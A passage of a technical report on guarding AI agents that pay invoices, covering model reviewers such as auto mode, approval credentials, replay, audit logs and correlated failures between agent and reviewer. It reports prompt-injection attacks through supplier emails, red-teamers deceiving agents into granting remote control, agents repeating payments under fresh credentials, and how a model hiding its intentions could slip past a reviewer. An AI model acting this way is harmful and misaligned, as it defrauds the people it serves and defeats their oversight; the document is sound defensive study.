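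Even among the actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

Wu and colleagues looked for harm hidden in a project's own tools. They built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. (They used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier, so Anthropic's own might have done better.)

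A stricter reviewer blocks too many harmless actions. When Wu and colleagues had a model review the whole conversation without any report of effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins because nothing in the text distinguished them from the harmful cases. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper reduced harm to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the twins. In one task, the reviewer refused a supposedly routine update because it had shrunk a database from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to Caper, for instance with a tool that does no harm until it runs outside the sandbox.

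The company can't rehearse a payment this way, because it can't send the money, look at the result and take it back. But it could apply a batch of changes to a copy of the supplier record and show the reviewer which account numbers would change.

*Ajar* (2026) shows that auto mode's verdicts also depend on the user's messages. The researchers had Claude Code's model propose various tool calls and recorded the verdicts. Auto mode allowed every call that the user's own message had instructed the model to make. This follows from the design, because the classifier looks for permission in the user's messages. A deceived user can therefore authorize an attack, as did the employee who pasted a stranger's prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise. By August Anthropic had listed leaks of code and secrets among the actions the classifier should never approve, whatever the user says. That helps against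 theft, but a user can still authorize many other kinds of damage.

### People and auto mode side by side

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans in August 2026 and published several comparisons that favored auto mode. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it ran, arranged or commissioned all of the comparisons.

Auto mode's classifier judged the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers and blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands it missed, so if a tired human had reviewed everything that auto mode approved, the total would have risen from 937 to 943.

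However, the study used clearly dangerous commands, which auto mode is good at recognizing. Its results don't show whether people are also worse than the classifier at judging what a user meant to allow. The classifier has to infer what a user meant by "clean up the PR", which the user already knows.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. For each session, a model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and the safety systems may not flag both kinds of session equally well.

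Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared, mostly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence of improvement, because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had prepared for.

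For the comparison with Codex, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the result.

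This comparison reflects the models more than the reviewers. With auto mode off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about two in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and no reviewer. The rate was more than two-thirds lower with Auto-review, which also restores the sandbox. A fairer test would pair both reviewers with the same agent.

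Willison, the programmer who proposed the dual LLM pattern, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents in 2026. One attack he had in mind was a malicious software package containing instructions for the agent.

### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* argues against relying on a model as a judge at all. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, assessed a range of agents over six months. Many had a system prompt that forbade risky behavior, and some had a second model to judge inputs or outputs. NVIDIA considers both defenses as probabilistic and unreliable as the model they protect, and says a few general techniques reliably defeat them.

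The testers often lied about the context, saying that they were debugging or were administrators, and the agents regularly complied. In one case, the agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its machine. The testers also led agents toward a secret in small steps, none of which looked alarming by itself. A coding agent can't do its job unless its judge lets it install software and run tests, but either action can run whatever code an attacker has put in the package. NVIDIA doesn't give success rates or name the judges it defeated, and it offers its own sandbox.

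The makers of model reviewers don't really dispute this. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it guarantees nothing. They add that it doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The reply to NVIDIA is that a model reviewer is one of several layers and only has to stop some of what the others let through.

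The strength of that reply depends on the other layers. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox handled 93% of actions without needing a decision from the reviewer. A company that runs auto mode without a sandbox relies on the classifier for nearly every shell command, which is much closer to the set-up NVIDIA criticizes. NVIDIA found that strict limits on outgoing connections slowed its testers down even when the agent cooperated, because they had to do everything through the conversation.

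The objection is also stronger when an attacker can talk to the agent as a user. Most of the agents NVIDIA attacked accepted instructions over chat, and several accepted them from anyone on the company's internal network. Auto mode judges what is allowed by what the user says, so it would offer little protection against such an attacker. The payments agent is better protected as long as its harness presents supplier emails as tool results and never as user messages.

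Fixed rules can also let attacks through. NVIDIA says lists of approved commands give only limited protection, because a list that allows software installation also allows the installation of malicious packages. It recommends keeping the list short and isolating whatever runs.

### Dividing the payments among the reviewers

For the payments agent, the policy gate should come first, and no argument should be able to overturn its refusals. It should check the recipient, the amount and repeated payments, as ScopeGate does. Claude Code also uses fixed rules alongside its classifier. A rule that forbids a tool applies in every mode, even the one that skips the other checks. Chrome's agent needs the user's confirmation to open any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, including banks.

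A model reviewer can check the payments that pass the gate for any that don't fit the request, such as an invoice for goods the company never ordered. It should get the order and the supplier record from the accounting system, and it should not see the email. A model that misses one in six bad payments is useful here because the gate has already blocked payments to a stranger's account.

The remaining actions, changes to the supplier record, are rare enough for a person to review. Rarity alone won't make the review good, since the testers in Anthropic's study, who had only the prompt to go on, missed about five out of six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. But an accounts employee who is asked to change a supplier's bank details can call the supplier on the number already on file and learn something that isn't in the email, the prompt or the model's context.

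## Tying an approval to the exact action that runs

When an accounts employee phones a supplier, confirms its bank details and approves a payment of €4,200, the check covers only that payment at that moment. The broker may send the money a second later or, if the payment waits for a nightly batch, several hours later. The check is useful only if the broker sends the payment the employee approved, which is the fourth premise in the argument for splitting the agent.

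### The gap between check and use

Programmers call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, meaning that something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. An attacker can exploit the gap by altering the payment or reusing the approval.

Suppose the agent writes the week's payments to a file and asks the reviewer to approve "the batch in payments.csv". The reviewer opens the file, finds nothing wrong and approves. If the agent has been hijacked, it can then replace one account number in the file with the attacker's. The approval identifies only the file's name, not its contents, so the broker sends that payment to the attacker.

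Reusing an approval is called replay. For example, an agent could reuse last week's approval for a €4,200 payment, and the supplier would be paid twice. The approval is genuine, so a broker that checks nothing else will accept it again.

Jing's system separates duties for an agent that runs commands on a computer. Jing found two flaws in its code. At first, an approval covered the agent's description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run the replacement. A later version still accepted the same approval more than once.

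### What an approval credential contains

The remedy is an approval credential, a signed, single-use permit that names one exact action. It relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns any string of bytes into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single character of the input changes the hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find two inputs that have the same hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given text. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the text and that it hasn't changed since.

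For the payments agent, the protocol goes like this:

1. **The agent proposes the payment as a typed record.** The record has fixed fields for the account, amount, currency and invoice number, so nobody has to interpret a sentence.
2. **The broker issues a one-time number.** It picks the number at random and remembers it for a few minutes.
3. **The reviewer checks the record and hashes it.** The hash covers the record's exact bytes.
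4. **The reviewer signs.** The signature covers the hash, the version of the policy that the reviewer applied, an expiry time and the one-time number.
5. **The broker checks the credential.** It hashes the record it is about to send, without relying on the hash the agent supplies, and compares the result with the signed one. It also checks the signature, policy version, expiry time and one-time number.
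6. **The broker records the number as used and then pays.**

As a formula:

**credential = (h, v, t, n, s), where h = H(action) and s = Sign(h ‖ v ‖ t ‖ n)**

H is the hash function, v is the policy version, t is the expiry time and n is the one-time number. The symbol ‖ means the values are joined in a fixed format, and s is the reviewer's signature on the result.

Suppose the record says to pay €4,200.00 to the supplier's account for invoice 1187, and its hash begins with 8d41. The reviewer applies version 12 of the policy, lets the approval expire at 14:10 and signs with the one-time number 58213. The agent can carry this credential to the broker without being able to do much with it:

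| What reaches the broker | Result |
|---|---|
| The approved payment at 14:03 | The broker marks 58213 as used and pays |
| The credential with a criminal's account in the record | Refused, because the new record has a different hash |
| The same, with the hash in the credential changed to match | Refused, because the signature no longer fits |
| The approved payment again at 14:05 | Refused, because 58213 has been used |
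| The approved payment, held back until 15:00 | Refused, because the approval has expired |
| The approved payment, after the company adopts version 13 | Refused, because the policy has changed |

The last row addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's concern about systems that remember the result of an earlier check. If the company removes a supplier from its approved list at 14:04, an approval from 14:02 should no longer be valid.

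*SUDP*, the protocol in which a user signs for each use of a secret, follows nearly the same steps and adds two useful details. First, the party holding the secret cancels the one-time number even when a later check fails, so an attacker can't keep trying variations against the same number. Second, the approval supplies a key needed to decrypt the vault, so an attacker who copies the stored vault can't open it without an approver's device, and a buggy broker can't simply skip the approval. The protection is weaker once somebody approves an operation, because the decrypted secrets then remain in the broker's memory for a time.

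### Getting the bytes right

The signature covers bytes, so the reviewer and the broker must agree on what the bytes mean. *SUDP* requires a single fixed way of writing each record. If one program writes "4200" and another writes "4200.00", the hashes differ and the broker refuses a legitimate payment. A more serious error, which can lose money, is to write two different payments the same way. If a format joins the invoice number and the amount with nothing between them, invoice 11 for €4200 and invoice 1 for €14200 both become "114200", so an approval for the smaller payment also fits the larger one. No hash function can prevent this, because the inputs are identical.

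The reviewer also has to see what it signs. If the agent controls the approval screen, it can display the supplier's account while the record contains the criminal's. The display must come from software the agent doesn't control and show every field that matters.

The record must include everything that affects the payment. If it contains only the instruction "pay the account on file for this supplier", its hash stays the same when somebody edits the file. The record should contain the account number or a hash of any file it refers to.

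An agent can also obtain an approval issued to another agent. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) adds a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted scope to the approval. The verifier rebuilds this hash from the request and rejects any mismatch. A company's travel-booking agent then couldn't use the payments agent's approval, even with an exact copy.

*PACE* (2026) also binds the permit to the configuration, because otherwise the executor could run an approved call under settings that nobody checked. In the payments agent, for example, somebody might point the "bank" connector to another web address. The payment record would not change, but the request and its bank token would go to a stranger. Including a hash of the connector's settings in the signed text would prevent this.

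### One decision, two approvals

A single-use credential doesn't guarantee a single payment. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent with permission to transfer $500 once. The transfer succeeds, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the money was sent, so it asks again and receives a new credential with a new one-time number. The money is then sent a second time, even though each credential was used only once. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, because the agent reuses the user's decision rather than the credential.

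Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat a request when its outcome is uncertain. They ran models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three repetitions of each, for 10,152 runs. Agents repeated the request in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% when the acknowledgment was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Every run had an uncertain outcome built in, so agents in normal use would repeat requests much less often. But repeated requests can occur without an attacker, since networks routinely lose replies.

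Their solution, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of each decision. The record's identity comes from the action and the user's particular confirmation of it, whichever credential the agent presents. A repeated request therefore finds the existing record and gets no new permission. Each permission then moves through three states:

1. **Issued.** The user has confirmed the action, and nothing has started.
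2. **Prepared.** The executor has claimed the permission and is about to call the bank. Only one request can make this change, even if several arrive together.
3. **Committed.** The bank has returned a receipt, and the executor has recorded it.

If the broker records that an approval has been used only after paying, a crash between the two steps may leave no record of the payment, and the broker may send it again after restarting. Recording the use first can instead leave it unclear after a crash whether the payment went through. CapLease handles this uncertainty by retrying with the same idempotency key, so a bank that has already paid returns the earlier result without paying again. The key must come from the stored record, because if the agent made up a new key for each attempt, the bank would treat each one as a new payment. If the bank ignores such keys, CapLease can still limit how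 many payments it authorizes, but it can't guarantee that the money moves only once.

Xu and colleagues tested several defenses on 282 workflows. Progent, which writes a policy for each task, blocked most unauthorized first attempts but let through every repeat under a fresh credential, because its policies don't count uses. CapLease blocked all the repeats, and so did an ordinary server database with the same records and rules. Xu and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from the lasting record and has little to do with the form of the credential. A company can probably get the same protection from the database it already uses for invoices.

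In the same test, *SUDP* stopped an agent from reusing a permit but not from getting a second one for the same confirmation. That result seems a little harsh, because the published protocol requires a new signature for every permit, so the approver would have to sign twice. But an automated reviewer might well do that, and so might a person who has already approved forty payments that afternoon.

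The lasting record works only if the system recognizes a repeat. Agents may write the same request differently the second time, with an extra default setting or another form of the account number. In 324 pairs of equivalent calls, a simple comparison missed 13.9% of the matches, and rules written for each tool missed 0.9%. The rules didn't mistake any of 324 pairs with different effects for repeats. For supplier payments, including the invoice number makes repeats fairly easy to recognize, because a retry has the same invoice number, while two separate rent payments of the same amount have different ones.

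### The EU rule on amount and payee

European banks already have to tie approvals to payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) applies when a bank uses strong customer authentication, which combines at least two of something the payer knows, has or is. This produces an authentication code, such as the number a banking app generates. Article 5 sets four conditions for online payments:

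- The payer is aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and payee.
- The code the bank accepts matches the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once. The regulation calls the link to amount and payee "dynamic linking", and *SUDP* names this kind of payment approval as its closest predecessor. The main difference is that bank payments have no autonomous agent between the payer and the bank's app.

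The regulation leaves open how the code is computed. Its recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases for the code. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that the code doesn't have to be computed on the payer's device. An approval credential like the one described above could therefore probably satisfy Article 5, although it would also need the two authentication factors.

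For batches, the rule is less strict than requiring a hash of the full record. The code has to be specific to the batch's total and to the payees, but not to each payee's share. Suppose a batch pays one supplier €9,000 and another €1,000. If somebody swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so a code that meets only the regulation's minimum would still be valid, while a hash of the whole list would change.

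A company's bank also might not apply the rule to the company's agent. Under Article 17, banks may skip strong authentication for payment systems that only businesses can use, if the authorities are satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. Article 13 lets banks skip it for payees on the payer's list of trusted beneficiaries, but they must apply it when the payer creates or changes that list. This resembles the arrangement in which a person reviews changes to the supplier record and fixed rules handle routine payments.

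The EU is preparing to replace the directive behind this regulation. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that most of the new package won't apply until late 2028 or 2029, so companies that are building payment agents now still have to follow the existing rule.

### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to shopping agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed version 0.2, released in April 2026. The merchant first signs the final shopping cart. The user then approves two documents, called mandates, one for the merchant and one for the companies that process the payment. Both contain a hash of the signed cart, so a payment mandate fails if somebody attaches it to a different cart. Software without a language model displays the mandates to the user and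 collects the approval.

Version 0.2 also lets the agent shop while the user is away. The user signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent later signs each purchase with its own key. The agent's signature adds no second party under the smallest-set test, because a hijacked agent can sign whatever the attacker wants. The protection comes from the limits, which the merchant and the payment companies check for themselves.

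Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one way of deploying it. They demonstrated all eight on a test system they built, because no complete public deployment existed. An attacker can manipulate the product listings, tool results or messages that the agent reads before anyone signs, without needing to forge a mandate. The user then approves an unwanted purchase, and every signature is valid.

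The supplier's email can defeat the payments agent in the same way. If the reviewer accepts the new bank details, it signs a record containing the criminal's account, and the broker makes exactly the payment the reviewer approved.

### Jing's 313 cases

Jing measured how much each part contributes in a system with a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. The agent can submit a command as text or as a typed record. The gate has 17 rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny", and the executor checks the approval again before running anything.

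The benchmark has 313 cases. Of these, 54 are normal tasks, 74 are openly dangerous operations and 122 are dangerous operations disguised so that a rule may not recognize them. Another 31 attack the approval by altering a file after approval, forging an approval or using one twice. The last 32 break something, such as the policy file, to test whether the system refuses to act. Jing ran the cases on eight variants of the system, from no protection to the full design, and finalized the benchmark before testing any of them.

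The most informative variants are these:

| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Attacks on approvals blocked | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | – | 0% |
| Gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 2 of 27 | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 61.3% | 0% |
| Plus a check of the file's bytes before it runs | 30.8% | 90.3% | 0% |
| Plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 90.3% | 11.1% |

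(The attack success rates cover the 117 disguised commands that could actually run.)

Checking the bytes raised the number of blocked attacks on approvals from 19 to 28 out of 31 but made no difference to disguised attacks. In a disguised attack, the gate misreads the command and approves it, and the executor runs that same command, so the byte check finds no change. The sandbox blocked most of the remaining disguised attacks but none of the remaining attacks on approvals.

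Jing also tried to run the altered files, with a decoy file for the attack to delete. Two of the seven ran and deleted the decoy before the byte check was added, and none ran afterwards. Making approvals single-use raised the share of replays blocked from 77.8% to 100%. The executor itself records each use, so a failure in a later step can't leave an approval open for reuse.

Testing uncovered four defects that the design review had missed. The replay flaw at first looked like a passing test because the recorded verdict was the expected one, and it was discovered only when a used approval went through a second time. Another bug made two kinds of request fail every time, which looked like strict checking. A company that buys or builds such a system should therefore try to replay an old approval and alter a new one on a test account, even if the design document is convincing.

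### Models told only to seek approval

Jing told three models to seek approval but put no gate around them, and all three did badly on the disguised cases. By majority vote over five attempts, Claude Opus 5 permitted 89.8% of 59 disguised operations, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash permitted 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra permitted all of them.

These figures depend heavily on how Jing scored requests for confirmation. Jing counted them as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would end up approving its own requests. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls. The assumption suits an agent that runs overnight. With an attentive person available, the models would have done better, and the gate might have too, since its "ask" verdicts also counted as permission.

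The models refused fewer normal tasks than the full system. Opus 5 failed to carry out one of 30, and the others carried out all of them. The full system refused 11 of 54 at first, but five of these refusals were errors in the simulated sandbox, which treated reading a file as writing to it. The other six are the 11.1% in the table. The gate refused no normal tasks, but it allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox didn't let the agent write to. Giving both the same list of folders should prevent many of these refusals.

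### How far to trust the 7.7%

The 7.7% comes from a simulated sandbox, and it is close to the real sandbox's figure partly by luck. The simulation predicted that five of the 94 commands Jing re-ran would do harm, and five did, but none of them were the five it had predicted.

The real failures were also milder than one would expect from the average. In three of them, the agent deleted files inside its own workspace, where it is allowed to write. In another, the agent's own temporary files made the result unclear. The agent clearly escaped the sandbox in only one, where it deleted a file outside the workspace, on another drive that the sandbox turned out not to protect against deletion.

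Better evidence for the sandbox comes from running the same commands with it on and off, a comparison that doesn't depend on the simulation. In 88 valid pairs, 45 commands ran only with the sandbox off, and none ran only with it on.

Everything else depends on a benchmark that Jing ran on a single Windows computer. With 117 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the 7.7% rate runs from 4.1% to 14.0%. The study doesn't cover colluding agents or malicious software packages. The comparisons between neighboring variants are more trustworthy than the absolute rates, because each of the last two steps in the table adds only one protection and uses the same cases.

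The results should apply only partly to payments. Most of the disguises exploit the many ways to write a command, and a typed payment record can be written in far fewer ways. But altered files and reused approvals threaten payments as much as they threaten commands.

### The auditor and the missing records

The auditor uses a log to check actions after they have run. In Jing's system, the log records each decision, execution, receipt and completed case, and the agent can't write to its storage. Jing also keeps hashes of the gate's code and policy file out of the agent's reach, so the auditor can tell if someone has changed the code or the policy file.

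For the payments agent, the auditor's main job is to match the bank statement against the approvals. A payment without an approval means somebody bypassed the reviewer. Two payments with one approval mean the broker missed a replay. An approval marked as used with no matching payment probably means something crashed. The bank statement is the best starting point because neither the agent nor the broker can edit it. If the company keeps the signed credentials, the auditor can also recheck each signature without relying on anyone's account.

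All of this requires a complete log, but Jing's log lost records when several processes wrote to it at the same time. It was complete when the test cases ran one after another. With two simultaneous writers, 9.66% of the records disappeared, rising to 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Twelve entries were also cut off partway. The losses raised no errors, and the program that read the log skipped damaged lines without reporting them.

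The fix combined a lock that lets only one process write at a time with saving each entry to disk before moving on. No entries were lost with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A company paying invoices would hardly notice the delay, since writing an entry takes far less time than a bank transfer.

Lost records could cause a payment to run twice, as well as spoil an audit, because Jing's executor checks the same log to see whether an approval has already been used. If the entry recording that use disappears, the approval could look new. Jing doesn't report that this happened, but the risk is a good reason to keep used approvals in a database that either saves an entry or reports a failure, as Xu and colleagues do.

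A long log slows approval checks. At 50,000 lines, which a few hundred decisions a day produce within a month or two, checking the oldest approval took 676 milliseconds. Reading the log backwards from the newest entry cut the time for recent approvals to under a millisecond, but the oldest still took 228 milliseconds. Short expiry times help here too, because the broker can reject an expired approval without searching the log.

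The auditor should also answer to someone other than the people who run the agent. The European Commission requires banks to have their security measures audited by people who are operationally independent. In a small company, the auditor might be an outside bookkeeper who receives the bank statement directly. Checking it daily can catch an unapproved payment before the next one leaves, while a dozen may accumulate between quarterly checks.

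## When the agent and its reviewer fail together

An approval credential doesn't help if the reviewer was wrong to approve the payment. Suppose a fraudulent email convinces the agent that a supplier has new bank details, and a model reviewer reads the same email and believes it too. Two components have checked the payment, but the criminal only had to write one email. The fifth premise in the argument for splitting the agent is that the reviewer and the vault don't fail for the same reason as the reasoning component. (Researchers also study models that collude deliberately, but two models can fail together without any intent to.)

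### The chance that both fail

A harmful payment goes through only if the agent proposes it and the reviewer misses it:

**P(harm passes) = P(agent proposes it) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the agent proposed it)**

Suppose an attack gets the agent to propose a harmful payment 5% of the time, and the reviewer misses 17% of harmful payments overall. The 5% is invented, and the 17%, used only for illustration, is auto mode's miss rate on overeager actions. If the two failures are independent, so that neither makes the other more or less likely, 5% × 17% = 0.85% of attacks succeed.

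If the failures are correlated, the calculation needs another term. With p for the agent's failure rate, q for the reviewer's and ρ for the correlation between them, it becomes:

**P(both fail) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))**

| Correlation | Attacks that succeed | Share of the agent's harmful proposals that the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 50% |
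| 0.51 (the maximum for these rates) | 5% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the number of successful attacks. The attack success rate can't exceed 5%, because the reviewer can't let through a payment that the agent never proposes. At 5%, the reviewer stops none of the attacks that get past the agent, although its overall miss rate is still 17%.

The agent's and reviewer's failures can be correlated even if the two never communicate, because some emails are more convincing than others. Suppose one fraudulent email in ten is very well made. The agent falls for half of those and none of the rest, or 5% overall. The reviewer also misses half of the well-made ones, but only about 13% of the rest, or 17% overall. Both then fail on 2.5% of the emails, as in the third row of the table.

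A miss rate measured on ordinary cases can therefore be misleading. A company that tests its reviewer on a broad sample of fraudulent payments will measure a 17% miss rate. In use, the reviewer receives only the payments that have already fooled the agent, and in this example it misses half of them. Auto mode's 17% is less misleading than most such figures because it comes from actions Claude really proposed. Its 5.7% miss rate for leaks comes from invented attempts, so the rate for leaks that an agent actually attempts could be quite different.

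### What a reviewer can share with the agent

Independence depends on what the two components have in common, and they can have several things in common at once:

| What they share | How one cause can make both fail |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Wording that misleads the model misleads both copies of it |
| Training data | Two different models have learned the same bad habit, such as trusting a familiar company name |
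| Material they read | One email contains text aimed at the agent and text aimed at the reviewer |
| Host | An attacker who takes over the machine can change the agent's code and the reviewer's rules |
| Administrator | One stolen login can loosen the agent's permissions and the reviewer's policy |
| Vendor | One faulty update changes the behavior of both |

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes having several models certify an action, adds shared prompt templates and shared reference documents to the list. It treats the correlation between such models as potentially high unless calibration data justify a lower estimate. That seems like the right default, since companies rarely measure this correlation.

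The commercial reviewers are independent in only some of these ways. Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic introduced it, so a Claude model was reviewing a Claude agent. The two shared a vendor and presumably much of their training data, but they had little input in common because the classifier's view was restricted. The vault and broker in the payments agent share none of the first three items with the agent, because they are ordinary code that never interprets an email. They can still share a host and an administrator with it.

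### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers hoped for independent failures long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them fail at once is tiny.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27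 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a more heavily tested program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 shared failures.

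In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Some of these faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line but left out one of the possible arrangements. The program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer had several faults that also appeared in other people's programs.

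Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They cautioned that their result came from one small program and showed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the technique still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the attacks misdescribed their work. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures are extremely rare, no experiment can confirm that they are independent, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

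Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared across vendors and languages, and pairs of programs from different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs.

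Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from one very bad program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in a group could outvote it. The worst group of three still failed 419 times. Voting therefore dealt well with mistakes that only one program made, but it did nothing about mistakes that two of the three shared.

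### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' errors. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the answers of 349 models to another 12,032, and 20 models' ratings of job applicants. To exclude easy questions that every good model gets right, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on only the questions both got wrong. In the 71-model set, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers.

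Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points in that set and nearly 7 in the larger one. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for a company that plans to buy the two best models on the market and have one check the other. Company names are also an imperfect guide to which models will make the same errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

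They also showed that when one model acted as a reviewer and graded the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. This happened because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

The more recent *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority sometimes outvoted the models that were right.

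Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the same kind of correlation as ρ in the formula above. Across 15 current models on a mixture of benchmarks, the correlation averaged 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On a harder benchmark the figures were 0.40 and 0.38, so changing the developer made only a small difference in both cases. With the illustrative rates for the payments agent, even a correlation of 0.38 would mean that the reviewer missed about four in five of the agent's harmful proposals. The actual share would probably differ, because Chen's models all answered the same benchmark questions, whereas a reviewer has a different task from the agent and may have different information.

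Chen's main argument is that in systems with more than two models, the correlations between pairs can hide how often all the models fail together. Suppose an agent and two reviewers each fall for two out of four emails, and any two of them have exactly one of those emails in common. If every pair has the same email in common, that email fools all three and the payment goes through. If each pair has a different email in common, no email fools all three. The pairwise correlations are identical in the two cases. In practice, models seem to all fail together more often than the usual statistics imply. In a larger set of 67 models, all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

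All of this evidence comes from models working separately. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested pairs of agents in which one hands work to the other, in a preregistered study of 18,000 tasks with fixed scoring rules. When both agents ran on the same model, Mistral Small, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Some of that overlap may come from the handoff, since poor work by the first agent can spoil the second's. But replacing one agent's model with a different one significantly weakened the link between their failures. Using a model from another vendor brought no significant further improvement, though the researchers had predicted it would. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and its 90% figure applies to one fairly small model.

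### Models that judge their own work

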